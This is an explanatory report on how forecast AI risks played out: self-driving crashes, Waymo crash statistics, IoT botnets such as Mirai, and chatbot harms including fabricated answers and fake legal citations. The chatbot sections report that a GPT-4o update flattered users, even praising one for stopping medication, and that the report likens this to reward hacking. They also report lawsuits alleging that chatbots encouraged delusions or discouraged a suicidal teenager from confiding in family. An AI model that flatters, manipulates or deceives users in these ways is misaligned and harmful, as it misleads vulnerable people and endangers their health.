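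| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in its lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her directly ahead and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

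Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the collision had become unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

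The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because both companies thought the two systems were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but even a much worse result would have been better than the actual impact at 39 mph.

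With these protections missing, safety depended on the operator. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

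The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division, according to Fortune (2019).

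The worry about inattentive drivers clearly belongs under *named and occurred*. The Moral Machine is little help in understanding this crash, because the software never classified Herzberg as a person and had no second victim to weigh against her. But Uber's engineers had made a moral choice when they accepted more danger to pedestrians in return for fewer false alarms. They made that choice in advance and under uncertainty, and it applied to everyone the car might meet.

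### Driver assistance

Driver assistance systems, of which Tesla's Autopilot is the best known, steer and brake but require the driver to stay ready to take over. Ordinary car owners who use them therefore have to watch the road, as Uber's operator was paid to do. In April 2024 NHTSA finished a review of 956 crashes and reported at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

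Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings to drivers. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

The fatal crashes, of which there were at least 13, show that drivers can fail to notice when a system needs overruling, a danger McKinsey described in 2019, well beyond test cars. They do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Judging that would require knowing how many miles people drove with it, on which kinds of road, and the death rate for similar drivers without it.

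### Cruise in San Francisco

A robotaxi has no driver to become distracted, but its software can still misclassify a situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

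California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The ethics debate had focused on the moment before a collision, and hardly anyone discussed what a car should do immediately afterwards, when someone may be lying underneath it. A human driver might also have hit the woman, but would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

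The company's conduct after the crash hurt its business at least as much as the software fault did. Writers on responsibility, such as Marijn Janssen in the Swansea paper, had mostly asked which firm would be to blame when a system went wrong. In this case, regulators knew which company to question but had trouble getting a full account from it.

### Waymo's crash rate

Driverless taxis spread about as slowly as Brooks had predicted, so it took years to collect enough miles for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has by far the best record to examine. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

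Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The calculation over the whole distance is simple:

- crashes expected from human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023
- crashes that Waymo's cars had: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182
- difference: about 841 fewer crashes, or 82 percent

Waymo's 182 injury crashes seem like a lot without the miles driven. The number will also keep growing as the fleet does, even if each car becomes safer, so a newspaper reader who sees only the crash count could easily mistake Waymo's expansion for a decline in safety.

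The human baseline matters as much and takes more judgment. Waymo starts with police crash records for passenger cars in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of them to the police, while Waymo must report any crash in which someone claims to have been hurt.

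Two other baselines show how much these choices affect the result. One leaves out the correction for unreported crashes. The other uses the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five areas, for every city:

| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Reduction by Waymo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 1,023 | 82 |
| No correction for unreported crashes | about 2.56 | about 696 | 74 |
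| Phoenix rate everywhere | 1.95 | 529 | 66 |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the Phoenix rate is a poor baseline for San Francisco. The reduction is still large, so Waymo's result does not depend on a single favourable assumption. Even with no correction for unreported cases in the human figure, Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58.

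Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) notes that the research, part of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review, and that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results may not hold for country roads or snow. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones.

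Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of death rates. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so one fatal crash more or less could greatly change the result.

The figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In some of them another driver presumably ran into the Waymo, which even a very good driver cannot always prevent.

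### Faults that crash rates miss

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anything. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Schools in Austin recorded 19 cases in which Waymo's cars broke this rule, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

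Waymo announced a software recall in December 2025 and said it had updated every affected car by mid-November. Most of the known school bus safety violations happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

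Twenty-five violations are hard to judge without knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus or how often human drivers make the same mistake. If the update failed, that would be more worrying. One supposed advantage of driverless cars is that a company can correct a fault in every car at once, but this helps only if the correction works. Because the cars share the same software, a fault in it also affects the whole fleet.

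*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports another recall, after several Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. During the San Francisco power cut, cars blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff. A crash table would not record this, even if the cars had held up a fire engine.

These failures, like the dragging by Cruise's car, were barely mentioned in the debate about self-driving cars. They happen when an unusual situation calls for common sense or when many cars need human help at once, and they have little to do with choosing a victim. Reading about the Moral Machine would have given a city official preparing for robotaxis no reason to ask Waymo how many people it would have on duty during a power cut.

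The choice of whom to hit is best classed as *named but smaller or later than expected*. It has not been the central issue in any well-known crash. Awad and colleagues had warned that such cases would be hard to count, since people who die in crashes cannot describe the choices they faced. But driverless cars record what their software detected and planned, so if these dilemmas were common, investigators with access to those records should by now have found some clear examples.

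The fear that hackers would take over cars also had a sound technical basis. In 2015 two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, with the driver's agreement, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers have since found many more flaws in cars, but there is no well-documented case of a criminal causing a crash by hacking a car remotely. This may be partly because of the recall and partly because stealing data or money is more profitable.

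### Why connected devices appeared on lists of AI risks

The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver, and the researchers got in through its internet connection. Business writers linked such weaknesses to AI through the data collected by Internet of Things (IoT) devices. To predict pump failures with software, for example, a factory first had to fit sensors to its pumps, so a single project brought in both the devices and the model. A hacker could then use a sensor to get into the company's network or feed false readings to the model.

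Ruggero Contu, a research director at Gartner, said organisations often had no control over where the software and hardware in connected devices came from. Gartner (2016) predicted in April of that year that by 2020 the IoT would be involved in more than 25 percent of identified attacks on businesses but receive less than 10 percent of security budgets.

Like Gartner's figure for erroneous AI projects, this one is hard to check, partly because Gartner did not say whether an attack "involved" the IoT if, for example, a hacker went through a printer to reach a database. The nearest figure is from a survey reported in Gartner (2018), in which nearly 20 percent of organisations had seen at least one IoT-based attack in three years. The survey figure is a share of organisations rather than attacks, so the 20 percent would include a company that saw one attack through a camera and a thousand through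 email.

In 2016, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on IoT security would reach $547 million in 2018. By March 2018, its forecast for the year was $1.5 billion. Between the two forecasts, a very large attack had shown the harm that insecure devices could do. Companies may have taken the threat more seriously than Gartner had foreseen, or Gartner may have changed what it counted.

### How Mirai worked

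Mirai was malicious software that took over routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016 and assembled them into a botnet, a network of machines that one attacker controls. The attacker used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which a huge number of machines send traffic to a website or network until it can no longer serve its real users. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how it spread:

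1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins through an old system called Telnet.
2. When one answered, the infected device tried ten combinations of username and password, chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that owners had never changed.
3. If a combination worked, it sent the address and login details to the attacker's server.
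4. A separate program logged in and installed Mirai.
5. The new victim started looking for others while it waited for orders to attack.

Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected machine could soon reinfect it. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks in about five months. One hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made many popular sites unreachable for part of a day. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1 terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time.

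None of these steps used machine learning. The software tried passwords from a short list, which worked because manufacturers had sold so many devices with the same passwords. The attacks mostly harmed the owners of the targeted websites. Someone whose camera was part of the botnet might notice nothing, so they had little reason to fix it or pay more for a safer one.

### Later botnets and device-security laws

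Mirai's source code has been public since September 2016, and other criminals have built on it. The largest recent botnet, Aisuru, used routers, cameras and security appliances, as well as rented machines in data centres, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025). In October 2025 it attacked at up to 29.7 terabits per second, almost thirty times the rate of the attack on OVH. Cloudflare has since recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second.

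Estimates of Aisuru's size differ widely. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) puts it at 1 to 4 million machines. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Arelion, a network operator, counted more than 500,000 and attributed about a third of the attack traffic on its network to Aisuru. The two companies see different parts of the internet, and infected machines often change addresses, so they are easy to count twice.

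Cloudflare (2026) reported blocking over 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour between July and September 2026. It counted 18.2 million attacks on the network itself, as opposed to a particular website's software, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Nearly all were small and ended within ten minutes. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third.

Cloudflare links that fall to police action against Aisuru and three other large botnets. The police acted early in 2026, but there were still 805 of these attacks in the second quarter, so their action may not fully explain the fall. New botnets have already appeared. In August, Mirai-type software produced 46.5 percent, by volume, of the attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked at the network level. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks and counts only those on its own customers and network,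 but there is little doubt that this ten-year-old method is still in use.

Governments were slow to respond to the password problem. Gartner predicted in 2018 that regulation would become the main reason for companies to buy IoT security by 2021. It was probably right that regulation would push companies to buy it, but several years too early. Since January 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security, such as a different password for each device. Britain banned common default passwords in April 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates, but its main requirements do not apply until December 2027.

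A ban on shared passwords would have stopped Mirai's original method almost completely. But such a ban doesn't cover devices that people already own, which may stay plugged in for ten years, and newer botnets also infect devices through software flaws. The European rule on updates could therefore matter more than the password rules.

### How much of this was AI

The crashes were mostly AI failures in the ordinary sense. Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian, and Cruise's misclassified a collision. Both companies' decisions made the results worse, but each failure began when the software misinterpreted sensor data.

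Large attacks through connected devices also happened, so that warning is *named and occurred* as a warning about computer security. It hardly belonged among warnings about AI, because the harm came from cheap devices with bad passwords and would have happened even if nobody had trained a model on their data. AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, which may connect the two risks, but botnets were a serious problem long before that.

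The label affected who was likely to deal with the problem. A company that made its AI team responsible for its cameras would have put experts in bias and model accuracy in charge of work that was mainly changing passwords, installing updates and keeping the cameras on a separate network. Attacks that corrupt sensor readings to mislead a model do involve both AI and device security. Researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks in the laboratory, but there are few if any well-documented cases of serious harm.

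## Chatbots: from offensive replies to false answers and dependence

Between 2015 and 2020, companies that used chatbots worried mostly about being embarrassed by them. Large language models brought two bigger problems. People acted on false answers, and some became deeply attached to chatbots, which contributed to delusions and deaths, according to a growing number of lawsuits.

### Tay and the lesson companies drew

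On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to write like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some so racist and sexist that Microsoft took it offline.

Users needed little skill to make Tay post an insult, because it would repeat a message on request. But it also produced offensive replies without being told what to say. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it "was made up". Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay's sister chatbot, Xiaoice, had already held more than 40 million conversations in China, apparently without a serious incident, but that experience was little help with users who wanted a bot to misbehave.

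Business writers treated Tay mainly as a warning about reputation. MediaPost, a trade publication for marketers, linked it to a Forrester report on social media that warned of mistakes and malicious behaviour "eroding the brand". In *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, Microsoft vice president Lili Cheng (2018) advised companies to think of a chatbot as "an extension of your brand" and to keep each bot to its job. A bot that takes pizza orders, for example, should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. Microsoft also offered software to detect offensive text.

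This is good advice for a pizza bot but much less useful for ChatGPT, which people like because it will discuss almost anything. A filter for offensive language also lets a polite false answer through. Offensive replies didn't disappear completely either. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). xAI blamed a change that made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and said the change had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had lasted. Offensive replies are classed as *named and occurred*, but most of the warnings came after Tay, so they deserve little credit as forecasts.

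### Disclosure, privacy and bad service

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a voice with human-sounding hesitations. Critics objected that the person who answered did not know she was talking to a machine. That September California passed a law against using a bot online to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company can comply by disclosing that it is using a bot.

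Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, a training page for bot developers, tells them to respect users' privacy and handle data safely. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active at the time. Privacy is therefore classed as *named and occurred*. The potential harm has also grown, because people tell general-purpose chatbots more private things than they would tell a bot that only takes pizza orders.

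A more ordinary complaint was that chatbots gave bad service. In 2017 The Information reported that bots on Facebook's Messenger could handle only about 30 percent of requests without a person's help. Customers could tell when those bots failed, but a language model nearly always gives an answer, and a customer may not discover for weeks that an answer was wrong.

### Why language models make things up

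*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to the way models learn from text and to the tests developers use afterwards. In one example, the researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

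A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur in the training text, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. If the text doesn't mention a person's birthday, the model cannot work it out, but it has processed so many sentences about other people's birthdays that it can easily produce a date in the right form.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality. They imagine using a model to sort statements into true and false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. In simplified form:

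*error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − valid answers ÷ wrong answers − calibration error*

The sorting error is the share of statements wrongly sorted as true or false when half are true and half are false. The calibration error measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is usually small after the first stage of training.

If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability of being somebody's birthday, it cannot sort the right date from the wrong ones, so its sorting error is one half. With one right answer and 364 wrong ones, the formula implies that the model will be wrong at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, of the time, as we would expect if it picked dates at random.

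A related result covers facts that the model has partly learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably have not appeared at all.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers try to encourage this in later training, but the tests they use to compare models work against them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those tests, a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model so in advance. With a deduction of nine points, an answer is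 worth giving only if the model is more than 90 percent sure:

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no deduction | Average score, nine-point deduction | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −7.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

The mathematics does not show how much of the fabrication in real products comes from the tests. OpenAI also has some interest in blaming tests, many of which other people wrote, rather than its own training decisions. Another cause, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

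Some researchers think fabrication is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will fabricate on some possible input. That matters less than it may seem, because most users need reliable answers to ordinary questions, or to be told when the model has none. There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

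Letting a model look things up reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues, who found in 2025 that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still fabricated at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

### Who pays for a false answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

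The tribunal said Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Microsoft had likewise told developers, "You are responsible for your bot's actions."

Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked. The false answer may have come from a mistake in a canned script, although people often cite this case as an example of fabrication by a language model.

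In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had given a journalist a made-up account in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warns users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. Such warnings may protect an airline less, because its customers have good reason to trust its own website. Both rulings came from lower courts, and other courts may decide differently.

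Invented court cases are the best-documented false answers from chatbots. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Steven Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records at least six nonexistent decisions in the brief. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers made misleading statements and stood by the cases after the other side had challenged them.

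Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions from around the world. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 in late December 2025. It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. He added about five a day on average between May and October, though some may have been older decisions he had only just found.

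Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were American, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that such people often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they are probably also the least able to check its answers. Another 587 American cases involved lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 of these in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

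These are decisions in which a court discussed invented material, and many ended with only a warning. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, 116 list a professional sanction. The figures don't show that models fabricate more than they used to, since more people now use AI and judges have learned to look for fake citations. Nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed.

In one serious case, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT generated false police testimony. Such an error could harm the client far more than the lawyer.

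### Flattery and users in crisis

People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Training on their ratings can therefore teach the model to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything. Users posted examples, including one where it applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

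OpenAI said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. People who tried the new version before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The fault resembles reward hacking, with users' approval as the reward.

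In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which gives the numbers in the last column:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users (%) | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 1.2 million |
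| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and some people in that state will write to a chatbot. The important question is whether they then do better or worse than they would have without it, and we can't tell from the figures. But the figures show that a small fault in how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal person could affect a very large number of people.

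OpenAI said that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65 to 80 percent. The company itself defined what counted as unsatisfactory and measured the reduction, with advice from clinicians.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In an early case, in 2023, a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of conversation about climate change with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow told the newspaper La Libre that he would still be alive without the chatbot, a claim that no court has tested.

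Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, which means only that they were legally plausible. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether the chatbot had caused his death.

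The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he bypassed its safeguards. But on the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and similar harm.

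State governments have since sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their allegations.

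Deaths among users are weak evidence about a chatbot's overall effect. Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 suicides a year even without chatbots. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Transcripts are better evidence, but only of what a chatbot said in particular conversations. If a chatbot urged a suicidal teenager to keep his plans from his family, that was a dangerous fault, even if other users found comfort in talking to it.

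### Experiments on dependence and delusion

Controlled studies avoid the problem of judging from the worst cases, but most are short and don't focus on the people at greatest risk.

The largest trial of emotional dependence came from MIT and OpenAI in March 2025. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. At the end, the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

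Other experiments found benefits. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least over a few days. A chatbot could still relieve loneliness at first and lead to dependence later, which a trial lasting days would not detect.

The evidence on flattery is stronger because researchers could randomly assign people to flattering models. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave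 the flattery in place. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single session, not how they later treated the other person.

Researchers studying delusions can hardly assign vulnerable patients to a chatbot that might make them worse, so in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues sent eight models scripted messages from an imaginary user whose delusions deepened over 12 turns. The models often went along with the delusion, and offered a warning or a source of help in only about a third of the turns that called for one. This shows that the models could respond badly, but not how often they make real people ill. Newer models may do better.

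### What practitioners could have foreseen

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that replied to users by picking out keywords in what they typed. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He wrote in 1976 that short exposure to ELIZA "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was also disturbed that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy.

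The secretary's reaction shows why disclosure was a poor defence against attachment, since she already knew what ELIZA was. California's newer law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025, still relies partly on disclosure by requiring operators to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also requires a plan for responding to suicidal users, which deals with the danger more directly.

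Health researchers raised that danger in March 2016, the month of Tay's release, when Miner, Milstein and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine how four voice assistants responded to statements such as "I want to commit suicide". Only Apple's Siri and Google Now referred the speaker to a helpline. In 2018 Bickmore and colleagues had 54 people use voice assistants to answer medical questions. Of the 168 tasks they completed, 49 led them to choose an action that could have harmed a patient, and 27 of those actions could have been fatal.

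Microsoft also came fairly close. Cheng wrote that bots might help people with physical health and mental well-being, and advised developers to ask whether these conversations needed a person's judgement and empathy. A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* (2019) listed the same subjects among those where a badly designed bot could pose a significant risk. Both passages are brief and assume that a company knows which subjects its bot will handle. The IEEE's chapter on emotion went further, as did Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2021 gave the exploitation of users' trust its own heading.

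The verdict on false answers is still *named but arrived by another route*, but for dependence it differs between groups. Health researchers and the IEEE named parts of the problem, business writers *barely named* it, and some engineers were trying to produce the attachment that others feared. In December 2018, a month after Cheng's guidelines came out, Xiaoice's developers described it as a companion that met people's need for affection and belonging. They judged it by the length of its conversations, which averaged 23 turns, and counted its long relationships with users as a success.

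## How the record bears on ranking risks today

A company or government deciding which AI risk to address first can count past harms, ask experts, reason from what AI may soon be able to do, prepare for problems in general, or start with the worst possible outcome. People used each of these methods, or something close to it, between 2014 and 2021, so the record gives some idea of how well they work.

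### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors combine reports about the same event into one numbered entry. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. One of the editors, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries added from May to July into ten groups:

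| Kind of harm | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Invented citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and misuse of a person's likeness | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government decisions and civil rights | 8 |
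| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns against reading these numbers as a measure of how often each harm occurred. After noticing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched back through the local press for what the rest of the world had missed. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Without them, political influence would fall from second place to a tie with chatbots and agents.

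Each entry also counts once, however severe the harm. One describes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Another describes a college graduation in Arizona where software reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that relies on software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

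1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models then sort the individual articles, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
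4. Another model compares each new event with similar earlier ones and merges duplicates.

Articles that appear more than four days after an event will probably enter the monitor as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news may count several times. In mid-September 2026 the OECD put the monitor's total at about 17,629 incidents and hazards, but within days another version of its site showed about 17,048. The OECD also gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The total includes talk about harm as well as harm itself, such as a September entry that records a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security.

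The OECD accurately calls its monitor a "media discourse monitor". It notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so their growing number may partly reflect the growing amount of AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others fade. A theme can fade because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it, and the shares cannot show which.

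Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that global reporting covers a fraction of the harms people experience. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, but people rejected by a biased system seldom find out, so the fall is weak evidence that discrimination itself declined. Gradual harms are even harder to count. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to rate the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

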